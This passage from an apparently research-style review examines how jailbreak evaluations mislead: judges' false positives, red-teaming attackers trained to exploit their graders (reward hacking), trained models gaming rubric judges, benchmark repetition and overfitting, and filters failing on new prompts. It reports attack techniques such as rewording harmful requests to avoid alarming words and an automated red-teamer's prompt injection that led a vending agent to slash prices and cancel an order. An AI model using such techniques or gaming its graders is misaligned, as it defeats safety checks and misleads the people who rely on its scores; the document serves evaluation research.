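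ReliableBench also covers a narrower range of behaviours than HarmBench. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence. If so, a benchmark of easily judged behaviours will contain less propaganda, and a model that readily writes it will look safer than it is. Researchers can use ReliableBench to compare two attacks on its 41 behaviours, but not on the 59 that were dropped, where the judges' errors were greatest.

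### Willing or useful

The audits also differ in what their human labels are meant to measure. Schwinn and colleagues told labellers to assess whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its answer was correct, so code that would not run or instructions that would fail could still count as harmful. Souly and colleagues wanted to measure how much a response would help an attacker. Yan and colleagues counted an answer without real facts as a false positive, however malicious it sounded.

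Four responses to a request for onion soup show the difference:

| Response | Label if willingness counts | Label if usefulness counts |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | Harmless | Harmless |
| A cheerful, detailed recipe that would not work | Harmful | Harmless |
| A recipe with the right steps and invented quantities | Harmful | Partly harmful |
| A correct recipe with a lecture about soup | Harmful | Harmful |

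A judge that marks the last three responses as successes makes no errors under the first definition, so its precision is 100%. Under the second, the same verdicts include one false positive, or two if the response with invented quantities also counts as a failure, so its precision is 67% or 33%.

The coin-flip audit's result is more worrying because it used the broader definition. Its labellers could count wrong instructions as harmful, so factual errors alone do not explain why they rejected four in five flagged responses. Yan and colleagues' figures depend on the narrower definition. A judge instructed to detect compliance would be right to mark many of their altered answers as successes.

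A model's willingness to answer a harmful request matters to a developer checking whether safety training held, even if the answer is wrong, because a more knowledgeable model with the same weakness might answer correctly. The usefulness of the answer matters for estimating the danger from this model now. But usefulness depends on both willingness and capability, so a less capable model may score as safer than a more capable one that refuses just as often.

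Willingness is hard to label when a model fakes its answer. Labellers see only the request and the response, so they would probably give a deliberately flawed recipe that looks complete a 5 for full compliance, even though the model was withholding the real one. Labelling usefulness requires someone who knows the subject. Souly and colleagues made this labelling easier by choosing questions that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, which excludes the specialist knowledge that would be hardest to check.

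A definition of a successful attack also needs a rule for partial answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* labels its 400 responses as failed, partly successful or successful attacks, and counts partial success as success when calculating accuracy. Counting only full successes would turn some of the judges' correct verdicts into false positives. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes sorting responses into more detailed categories using a reference answer, which would at least make such choices visible.

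The right rule may also differ between requests, as it did in Wan and colleagues' labelling. *GuidedBench* examined 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022 and found that their scoring systems lacked criteria for individual requests. It supplies guidelines for each of its questions.

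## When the judge also steers the attack

The audits described so far checked responses that an attack had already produced. In many red-teaming tools, the judge's scores also determine which attacks the tool tries next, so the judge's errors can affect the prompts as well as the final score.

### The feedback loop

A tool with an in-loop judge repeats four steps:

1. The attacker, usually a language model, proposes candidate prompts for a behaviour.
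2. The target model responds to each prompt.
3. The judge scores each response.
4. The tool keeps, varies or reinforces the prompts that scored well, and the next round builds on them.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, for testing the safety filters around financial-services models. In each of a run's 50 rounds, the attacker writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. The tool compares each attack's score with the average for the same goal, then adjusts the attacker so that above-average attacks become more likely.

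The fourth step does not separate real successes from false ones. Suppose a target model gives out the onion soup recipe once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge catches every real recipe but also marks 1% of harmless responses as recipes. In those 1,000 attempts, the judge rewards one real success and about ten false ones, so the next round builds mostly on prompts that led to judge errors.

The damage depends on whether the judge's errors are systematic. If the judge errs at random, the prompts it wrongly scored as successful will do no better than others in the next round. If it wrongly flags every response that lists vegetables, the search will move towards prompts that elicit such lists, and the false positive rate will rise above 1%.

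A safer target makes the problem worse. If the model gave out the recipe once in ten attempts, real successes would outnumber false ones by 11 to 1. An audit of a small judge, Granite Guardian 3.0 2B, in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) fits this pattern. On the 20 prompts hardest to attack, almost all the successes the judge recorded were false. It wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the responses to those prompts, so a search that stops at the first accepted response would record a false success after about 70 tries on average.

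### Three degrees of coupling

Attacks differ in how closely their search depends on the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* chose its five attacks with this in mind:

| Role of the judge | Example | Effect of its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Scores finished attacks | GCG | Errors distort the score but not the search |
| Chooses among samples | Best-of-N | More samples bring more errors, and the tool keeps them |
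| Supplies the signal that guides the search | The version of GCG that uses a judge's score | The search can move towards responses that cause errors |

Tools such as TAP, which rewrite their prompts in response to a judge's scores, belong in the last row even though they do not train a model.

When a tool samples responses until a yes-or-no judge accepts one, taking more samples doesn't make the accepted response less likely to be a real success. If 20% of the accepted responses to a request are real successes, the tool's choice is real 20% of the time, whether it took ten samples or ten thousand to find. Training can lower that percentage because it changes which responses reach the judge.

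A judge that gives grades allows more selection, because the tool can look for the highest grade. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which concerns the training of chatbots, gives a formula for how far the best of n samples drifts from the model's usual output:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and here it measures drift from the original model. Choosing the best of ten samples gives a KL of 1.4, and choosing the best of 10,000 gives 8.2, so a thousand times as many samples produce only about six times the drift. In reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores, the drift keeps growing as training continues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that, for the same amount of drift, reinforcement learning exploited a flawed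 score more slowly than choosing among samples did, so its greater risk comes from how far it can drift.

Closer coupling gives an attack more opportunity to exploit the judge, but doesn't necessarily mean the attack exploits it more. In Schwinn and colleagues' corrected scores, for example, Best-of-N ranked below even the judge-guided version of GCG.

### What a trained attacker maximises

Reinforcement learning usually trains a red-teaming model to maximise

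E[R(x, M(x))] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the attacker, x is a prompt it writes, M(x) is the target's response and R is the judge's reward. E is the average over the attacker's prompts and the target's responses. The second term penalizes drift from π₀, the attacker before training, and β sets the penalty's weight. Liu and colleagues use a β of 0.02.

The penalty discourages gibberish and sudden changes in the attacker, but it applies equally to changes that elicit real harm and changes that trigger judge errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that such a penalty raised the training score a model could reach for a given amount of drift, but did not measurably improve its score from a second model that served as the ground truth.

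In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early warning that a tool with this objective could credit an attacker for finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target model. They called this an open problem and had only anecdotal evidence that narrower grading criteria reduced it.

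One of their own results shows how much an in-loop score can leave out. They trained several attackers against GPT-4 Turbo, including one whose training measured success only by the verdict of OpenAI's moderation service. That attacker reached an ASR of 96% according to the service, but 0% on rubrics for whether the response did what the particular goal required. Attackers whose training also used the rubrics reached 79–89% according to the service and 3–15% on the rubrics.

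The drop from 96% to 0% does not prove that the attacker exploited judge errors. Its training never rewarded it for meeting the specific goals, and its attacks were nearly identical, so it may have found one reliable way to elicit offensive text on another subject. Without human labels, nobody can tell how many of its successes were real but off-target and how many were the moderation service's mistakes.

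### Which errors training finds first

A judge can have many flaws, and training does not necessarily find the worst one first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with maths problems. They trained a small model using the verdicts of judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. Some judges accept empty answers, such as a single curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". For 14 patterns of this kind, Lyu and colleagues calculated in advance

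exposure = how often the model produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

The model learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of 36 main training runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only six. A flaw in the judge has no effect on training if the model never triggers it. The judge's acceptance rate matters more later in a run. Once most answers exploit one flaw, another pattern can spread only if the judge accepts it more often. In several runs, a second pattern replaced the first.

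Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight tries. Few answers to these problems earn a reward, so training reinforces each rewarded answer about 2.6 times as strongly as on easy problems. An attacker trained against a well-defended target is in a similar position, because it rarely earns a reward through an attack that really works.

The comparison with red teaming has limits. The model almost never produced these patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its earlier training data. The model also wrote the text that the judge read, whereas a red-teaming attacker writes only the prompt and has to get the target model to produce whatever misleads the judge.

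### Ordinary error or learned exploitation

A false success during training does not show that the attacker has learned to cause it, as Liu and colleagues caution. They found 274 cases, all confirmed by one author, in which their judge, Opus 4.8, counted an attack as successful although it had not achieved its goal. Because they selected cases in which the judge's explanation suggested a mismatch, the count does not show how common such errors are.

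The shortcut is easier to see in another of their tasks, where the attacker has to get a piece of personal information, such as a phone number, past a detector. The attacker could seem to succeed by leaving the information out, so the tool gives no credit unless it is there.

A trend over the course of training is better evidence of exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge, on the grounds that a fixed bias cannot make one curve rise while the other falls. The earlier formula for the observed ASR leads to a more sensitive test. If the judge's error rates stay fixed, its overstatement of the true rate, p, is

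observed ASR − p = FPR − (1 − TPR + FPR) × p

As long as the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate, a rising observed ASR means that p is also rising, so the overstatement shrinks. If the observed ASR and the overstatement both grow by more than chance would explain, the judge's error rates must have changed.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured a trend of this kind outside red teaming. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected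 between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

Part of the rise to 65% may have occurred because real improvement slowed, which makes errors a larger share of whatever is new even if the model has not learned to cause them. But the model trained with GPT-4o-mini also lost a quarter of its gains on a separate medical benchmark between steps 200 and 450.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacker at NVIDIA with a separate rubric for each goal. They found no significant examples of reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving its purpose. They saw more of it in earlier trials, where a single Garak detector supplied the reward. This suggests that varied rubrics make reward hacking harder, though they did not report how often it occurred in either case.

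Their trained attacker raised the ASR from 34% to 85% on the goals used in training, measured with the same kind of rubrics. On new goals, which Garak's detectors scored, the ASR rose only from 21% to 29%, although another version of the attacker reached 38%. Judge exploitation could explain some of this difference, but so could the change of goals. For some new goals, the ASR was zero because the automatically generated prompts had strayed from what the detector checks for.

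### The safeguards in GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) applies this kind of training on a much larger scale. Its training started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for its recent flagship models. GPT-Red mainly learns prompt injection, planting instructions in material that a target model reads, such as an email. OpenAI trains the targets at the same time to resist it.

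GPT-Red can query the target and receive feedback from language-model judges while it searches for an attack. OpenAI then discards those trial responses and runs the final attack again. The rerun removes successes that came from a lucky response, but a judging error that the attack reliably triggers would happen again.

Wherever possible, a program checks the result, such as whether the target revealed a secret PIN. For harmful requests, a rubric measures how close the response comes to the most harmful answer possible. Two filters are meant to prevent unearned reward on these requests. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The other rejects attacks that do not resemble a plausible user conversation. For prompt injections, programs and language models also check that the attacker has changed only what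 a real attacker could change.

Attackers can still exploit the judge when it is a program. In one example, the target's instructions forbid emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, and the program counts the Chinese characters as a violation. Few people would call an ordinary answer in Chinese a security failure. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

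The paper gives no measurements of the safeguards, such as how many attacks the filters rejected, how many unearned rewards got past them, or how often the rubrics agreed with people. Wallace and colleagues say they assessed the validity checks "qualitatively" and that the checks are highly effective, but readers have to take this on trust.

The paper measures how well GPT-5.6, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resists attacks from several test sets. For injections placed directly in a chat, five of the six sets come from OpenAI's trained attackers. One of the five includes attacks that exploit ambiguities in the reward function, so a better score on it may partly mean that the model has learned to satisfy the checking program. The sixth, TensorTrust, contains attacks from an online game.

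Another test used attacks that people wrote for a 2025 competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The automatic grader recorded one success, but human inspection showed that it was a grading error. One error is not enough to judge the grader's overall accuracy, but when real successes are this rare, it can account for the whole ASR.

The result that depends least on a judge is a demonstration in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red persuaded an AI agent running a vending machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This shows that GPT-Red learned in training to find real weaknesses, but not what share of its training rewards came from finding them.

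### Real attackers use feedback too

An attacker who wants harmful instructions from a model will read each refusal and adapt the next prompt. A test without feedback would underestimate that attacker, so a red-teaming tool can justifiably use a judge to steer its search. But it is a mistake to report that same judge's score as the result, because a response can satisfy the judge without giving the attacker instructions that work.

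Recent attack papers handle this differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that its attackers sometimes raised their scores without achieving the real goal, and advises against relying on a single automated metric. *REPRO* (2026) reports an ASR of 100%, but its search on each behaviour ends when the same judge that scores the result accepts a response. *AMT-X* (2026) uses the same jury of models to guide and grade the attack, and describes its ASR as an upper bound for an attacker who sees only the target's replies.

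The interpretation in *AMT-X* accounts for the advantage of knowing how the jury grades, but that knowledge helps a real attacker only to the extent that the rubric measures real harm. If some of the jury's successes are false, the reported ASR is higher than an attacker who wants usable answers could achieve. False successes may be rare, though, as Dingeto and Leeney found when they checked Claude Haiku 4.5 as both attacker and judge.

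Scoring the final attacks with a held-out judge can remove false successes from the ASR, but it cannot undo the in-loop judge's effect on the search. The tool may have stopped at a useless response that the in-loop judge counted as a success, or abandoned a promising approach because that judge missed a real one. Even an accurately scored ASR can therefore understate what a real attacker could achieve.

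## Tests of overfitting to fixed benchmarks

A better judge makes the attack success rate (ASR) more accurate for a benchmark's requests, but it doesn't make those requests representative. Whether a score carries over to other requests depends on how varied the benchmark is and whether developers have adapted their models or tools to it.

### How repetitive the lists are

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured repetition in AdvBench and in HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours. They used a small language model to convert each request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They counted a request as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other request reached a set threshold.

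At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are duplicates. Even at 0.99, which counts only almost exact copies, over 11% are duplicates. At 0.85, only about 11% of the requests are unique, compared with nearly 94% of 520 school maths problems from GSM8K. HarmBench is much less repetitive. At 0.85, 16% of its requests are duplicates, compared with 3.5% of a maths sample of the same size.

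Format probably explains some of the gap between AdvBench and the maths problems. A maths problem usually has several sentences with its own names and objects, whereas most AdvBench requests are a single sentence that opens with an instruction such as "write" or "develop". HarmBench is a fairer comparison because its standard behaviours are also short instructions. None of them are duplicates at a threshold of 0.9.

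At that threshold, AdvBench shrinks from 520 requests to 207 if each group of duplicates counts once. The 11% figure looks more drastic because it excludes those groups entirely. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours, presumably because they treated requests with a similar aim as the same even when the wording differed.

### What duplicates do to a score

Duplicates give some requests more weight than others. If a list contains ten wordings of a request for onion soup and one request for each other soup, onion soup counts ten times in the attack success rate (ASR). Golchin and Wetter expect repetition to make models look safer than they are, but that happens only if models refuse the repeated requests more often than the rest.

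Duplicates also make the score less precise than the length of the list suggests. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent requests that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of requests, m is the number in each group of duplicates, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes are within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). AdvBench's 520 requests form 207 groups, or about 2.5 requests per group. The effective sample size is 207 if ρ is 1 and about 300 if ρ is 0.5. Both figures assume groups of equal size, and unequal groups would lower them.

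For an ASR of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 520 independent requests, 7 with 207 and 13 with 58.

A random split of a repetitive list is also a poor test of overfitting. If every request has two close copies and a tester develops an attack on a random half of the list, about three-quarters of the requests in the other half will have a copy in the development half, so few of the test requests will be really new.

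### The noise in short lists

Short lists give imprecise scores even without duplicates. An attack that succeeds on 40 of 50 behaviours has an ASR of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. With 320 successes on 400 behaviours, the interval narrows to between 76% and 84%.

Many published tests are closer to the first case. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report that commonly used lists have 100 to 500 harmful requests and that researchers often test on only part of a list, sometimes as few as 40 requests. Many of these researchers explain little or nothing about how they chose the subset. In Beyer and colleagues' example, 75 successes in 150 give an interval of 42% to 58%. They calculate that key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI would have been inconclusive on public lists alone.

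These intervals reflect only the chance involved in which requests are on the list. They are valid only if future requests come from the same population, and they leave out the randomness of the model's responses. Small technical choices add further variation. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable set-ups, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and a longer list would not have removed that difference.

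Researchers use short lists of behaviours mainly because attacks take a lot of compute. At its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes for a single request. Beyer and colleagues concede that a short list is enough when the effect is large. If an attack succeeds on all 50 behaviours, the confidence interval for its success rate runs from 93% to 100%. Fifty behaviours are therefore enough to show that an attack is strong, but too few to rank two strong attacks.

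### Requests without alarming words

Golchin and Wetter also object to the wording of the lists. Phrases such as "without getting caught" appear often, although a real attacker would have good reason to avoid them. To test how much models rely on such cues, they instructed GPT-5.1 to rewrite each request without overtly alarming language but keep its purpose and details. They sent both versions to ten models. The table gives the average ASRs.

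| List | Requests | Original wording | After one rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

The attack success rate rose sharply for every model on every list. On AdvBench, it rose from 2% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and from 18% to 91% for Grok 4, which started with the highest rate.

The comparison is fair only if the rewritten requests are as harmful as the originals, but Golchin and Wetter don't report having people compare the two versions. They used GPT-5.1 again, this time as the judge. For each rewritten request, it rated whether the response was unsafe given the original purpose and, separately, whether the details would be usable in the real world. An attack counted as a success only if the response met both conditions.

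This procedure should catch a rewrite that has lost its purpose, but it has weaknesses. GPT-5.1 was in effect checking its own rewriting. The judge's instructions also included a description of the original harmful purpose only for rewritten requests, which could lead it to rate an innocuous response as harmful. The usability test excluded few responses, since on average the judge rated at least 98% of unsafe responses as usable. Human experts found the question harder and agreed with one another only 77% of the time.

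Three experts checked the judge on 100 responses. The judge matched their majority verdict on safety for 90% of the responses and on usability for 94%. But it marked 81% to 88% of responses to the first rewrites as unsafe. If the sample had a similar mix, a judge that labeled every response "unsafe" would have matched the experts on safety almost as often.

These doubts weaken the estimate of how much the ASR rose more than the evidence that it rose. If half of the recorded successes on the rewritten AdvBench requests were false, the ASR would still be 44%, more than eleven times the original figure.

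The increase does not show that the models had memorised AdvBench. A model that had learned to refuse only AdvBench's requests should do worse on other blunt requests, yet the ASR on StrongREJECT's original wording was just as low, even after Golchin and Wetter removed the 25 requests it shares with AdvBench. StrongREJECT is also public, so developers may have trained on both lists, but a simpler explanation is that models have learned to refuse blunt requests in general and are much weaker against indirect ones. If so, AdvBench tests a real ability but misses the weakness against indirect requests.

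Golchin and Wetter go further and suggest that developers' internal tests and safety training probably rely on the same alarming words. Their evidence is indirect, because they saw neither the tests nor the training. They also work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in dataset quality.

The finding matters most for red-teaming tools that send requests unaltered. Many tools already reword or disguise each request, and the rewriting in this experiment is an attack too. When Golchin and Wetter let GPT-5.1 revise its failed attempts, the attack success rate reached 90% to 100%. In that setup, GPT-5.1 judged both the attempts during revision and the final results, so the results after a single rewrite are more reliable.

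### Safety filters on public and new prompts

Most evidence comparing public prompts with new ones comes from tests of safety filters, models that read a prompt and decide whether to block it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best filter overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, a drop of 57.2 points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points.

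Three different causes could produce such a drop. Imagine a filter that should block every request for onion soup:

- **Contamination:** The filter's training data contained the public prompts, so it recognises "Give me a recipe for onion soup" but has not learned much about other requests.
- **Overfitting to a style:** The filter never saw the test prompts, but it learned from similar ones that "Give me a recipe for" signals a forbidden request. It therefore misses "How do I make onion soup?"
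- **Difficulty:** The new prompts come from a supposed caterer with two kilos of onions to use up. Any filter would find them harder, whatever its training.

The published drops need a correction for the mix of prompts before these causes are considered. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a filter that lets nearly everything through does much better on the public set. The last two columns below estimate each filter's accuracy on harmful prompts alone, assuming it handled harmless prompts equally well in both sets.

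| Filter | Public, all | New, all | Public, harmful only | New, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

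LlamaGuard-3-8B's published drop of 26 points nearly disappears. It missed most harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's drop remains and even grows slightly.

Differences in difficulty probably account for much of what is left. The public prompts tend to state a harmful aim openly or use well-known jailbreak texts from 2022 and 2023, whereas most of the new ones are disguised as business or research enquiries. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles expected to succeed. Some of them may not deserve blocking, such as a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering.

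Greater difficulty alone would not necessarily change the filters' ranking, though. Qwen3Guard outperformed WildGuard and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B on harmful public prompts but did worse than both on the new ones, so its advantage was specific to prompts like the public ones. Overfitting could explain this, but so could a policy of treating ambiguous business enquiries as harmless. Young accepts that the results cannot prove contamination.

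Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the filter with the smallest drop, is not a good example of generalisation either. It correctly blocked 50% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. For the rest, more than a third, it apparently gave no usable verdict, and sometimes it answered the request instead of classifying it. Because it already failed so often on familiar prompts, its performance had less room to fall on new ones.

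Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, compare their company's own filter's performance on a partially leaked test and a blind one. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and the true positive rate in a single number from 0 to 1. GuardNet scored 0.92 on 50 prompts written by a language model. Neves and colleagues acknowledge partial leakage in this test, because the model may have reproduced publicly known attack patterns. GuardNet scored 0.714 on 200 JailbreakBench requests that they describe as unseen, half of which were harmful.

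Even the lower score overstates GuardNet's performance. A filter that flagged every prompt would score 0.667 on this set, and GuardNet reached 0.714 only by flagging 53% of the harmless requests. Neves and colleagues also tuned the cutoff on the blind set itself, choosing the one that gave the best result. The AUROC, which does not depend on a cutoff, fell from 0.947 to 0.747.

The same paper reports a larger drop for another company's filter, protectai-v2, from an F1 of 1.000 to 0.000, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. But protectai-v2 is designed to detect prompt injection, and JailbreakBench's behaviours are plain requests without injected instructions, so the filter could miss them without having memorised anything. The paper's table also wrongly labels the 0.000 as the best score over all cutoffs, since a cutoff low enough to flag everything would score 0.667.

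### The same prompts, seen and unseen

The cleanest way to rule out differences in difficulty is to keep the test prompts the same and change only the training data. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie*, training simple classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations as it read them. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 datasets, including AdvBench, planted instructions and ordinary office emails.

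Cross-validation, the usual procedure, trains a classifier on part of every dataset and tests it on the rest. Fomin compared this with holding out one dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the one held out. Both procedures eventually test every prompt, so neither has harder prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the AUROC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. On HarmBench, a classifier trained on the other datasets was right only 43% or 65% of the time, depending on where in the text it read the activations.

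The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of those was enough to classify its prompts correctly. But performance fell by 12.5 points even on datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, so this shortcut does not depend on one-sided datasets. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, did not close the gap.

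Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only training examples of one type of attack, so some of the drop in performance may come from that gap rather than from reliance on a misleading shortcut. Either way, the classifier fails to generalise even though no test prompts leaked into its training data.

The official test sets that come with some of the datasets did not reveal this problem. The AUROC on them was 0.997, slightly higher than in cross-validation, because their prompts came from the same sources as the training data. Even without exact copies, a held-out list can be too similar to the development list to reveal overfitting.

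### How hard contamination is to prove

A high benchmark score is poor evidence of contamination when the training data is unavailable. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures the effect of deliberate contamination on maths and science scores. A small Qwen model trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, while a version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%. However, the contaminated model did no better than this clean version on one of the six benchmarks, and a third version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%. Refusals may be easier to memorise than solutions to hard problems, so contamination could have a larger effect on safety scores.

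A developer who has the training data can search it for test prompts. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a way to make models refuse more reliably, reports such a check, which found that one training set for a comparison method shared topics with the attack benchmarks but no exact prompts. But a search for exact matches misses reworded copies, which are common in lists such as AdvBench.

An outside tester usually knows less about a filter's training data. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) removes duplicates within and between datasets, then separates the datasets its filters were trained on from those they were not. This separation holds only for filters the researchers trained themselves. For other filters, they could not treat any of the public datasets as unseen. Writing new prompts, as Young did, solves this problem, but it is hard to make the new prompts as difficult as the old ones.

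A defence can also overfit to an attack method instead of a list. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 to resist GCG, which searches for prompts that make a response begin with an opening supplied by the benchmark. Beyer and colleagues point out that R2D2 also resists other attacks that target these openings, but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies on them much less. The openings can also distort comparisons between undefended models. Nearly all of them follow the pattern "Sure, here", so a model that naturally starts its answers differently is harder to attack by this method and looks safer than it is.

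### Direct evidence on attack tools

Far fewer studies test whether attack tools overfit, perhaps because many tools start afresh with each behaviour. GCG and PAIR can search for a new prompt for every request on the benchmark's list, which makes searching on test behaviours a normal part of the attack. A tool can overfit to the list only through what it carries over from one behaviour to the next, such as a fixed attack text, a trained attacker, or settings that the designers chose by trial and error.

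The most direct evidence of overfitting comes from the attacker that Padmakumar and colleagues trained. Its attack success rate rose far more on its training goals than on new ones, but the judge and the type of goal also differed between the two sets. Most of the 15 training goals involve offensive or abusive text, while all six new ones involve code or control codes for computer terminals. The test on new goals used 29,400 prompts to generate attacks, but its effective sample is very small because it covered only six goals.

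The timing of the gains is better evidence of overfitting. The ASR on the training goals was highest after three passes through the training data, but on some of the new goals it peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that the attacker starts to overfit to its training goals after the first pass. Differences in difficulty or judges cannot explain why the ASR later fell on the same goal with the same judge, but chance could, since it fell on only some of the new goals.

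Other research tests whether an attack tuned on one model works on another. Zou and colleagues reported that attack texts tuned on small open models also worked on GPT-3.5 and other commercial models. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this claim on more models and found that transfer was inconsistent. It was especially poor for Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, whose developers had used human or AI preferences in safety training. Texts tuned on such models did not transfer reliably either. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) used statistical analysis and interventions to study when and why such texts transfer.

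Poor transfer matters little when a tool searches for attacks on the model it is testing, but it matters more for a vulnerability scanner that uses stored prompts, because a low ASR on a new model may only mean that the prompts were tuned on other models. Trained attackers can have a similar problem. Padmakumar and colleagues' attackers transferred less well to Gemma 3 12B than to Qwen3-8B on the training goals, but not on the new goals.

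Wallace and colleagues want GPT-Red to work as a "drop-in" red teamer for any target model, testing set-up and scenario. It succeeded against the vending-machine agent, but one case cannot show how often it would succeed in other settings.

### HarmBench's validation and test split

HarmBench has rules intended to prevent overfitting. Mazeika and colleagues divided its 510 behaviours into 100 for validation and 410 for testing, and they forbid tuning an attack or a defence on the test behaviours or on any others with the same meaning. There appears to be no published audit of whether later papers comply.

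The ban on behaviours with the same meaning is hard to enforce. HarmBench's standard behaviours are modelled partly on AdvBench, so a designer who tunes a tool on AdvBench might break the rule without looking at HarmBench. Both parts of the split also come from the same source. If tools behave like Fomin's classifiers, a good result on the test part would be weak evidence that they succeed on requests from other sources.

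The split is also too small to detect moderate overfitting. For an ASR near 50%, the difference between the scores on 100 validation behaviours and 410 test behaviours has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. A measured drop of 8 points on the test behaviours would therefore be consistent with no true drop. Private and regularly renewed test sets address some of these problems.

### From filters to tools

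The filter studies are relevant to red-teaming tools because a filter is often part of the system that a tool tests. If the filter recognises the style of public prompts, the tool will report a lower ASR than an attacker with unfamiliar prompts would achieve. Some filters, including Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, also serve as judges, and their error rates may change when the behaviours are new. Young tested the filters on prompts instead of responses, so the results do not measure that change.

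The studies cannot show how much a tool's own performance would fall on new behaviours. A filter has to classify an unfamiliar prompt on the first attempt, while many tools can try again and learn from the target model's responses. A tool may therefore adapt to a behaviour that a filter would fail to recognise.

Overfitting in a tool also raises the ASR on a public list, while overfitting in a filter lowers it, so the two can cancel out. Suppose a tool writes a working attack for 80% of the behaviours on a public list, and the filter lets half of those attacks through, for an ASR of 40%. On new behaviours, the tool writes a working attack for only 50%, but the filter lets 80% of those through, so the ASR is still 40%. A tester who compared only the two ASRs would find no sign of overfitting, although both the tool and the filter had overfitted.

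## Ways to check and correct the judge

New behaviours can expose overfitting to a public list, but a judge still has to mark the responses to them. Testers can check its verdicts with a second judge or with human labels, and can also use the human labels to correct the attack success rate (ASR).

### A held-out judge

The tool searches for attacks with its in-loop judge and stores the final responses. A held-out judge then evaluates them, and the tester reports the attack success rate (ASR) under each judge. This takes one more verdict per response, which adds about $5 to a whole Garak scan at the prices Erez and colleagues paid.

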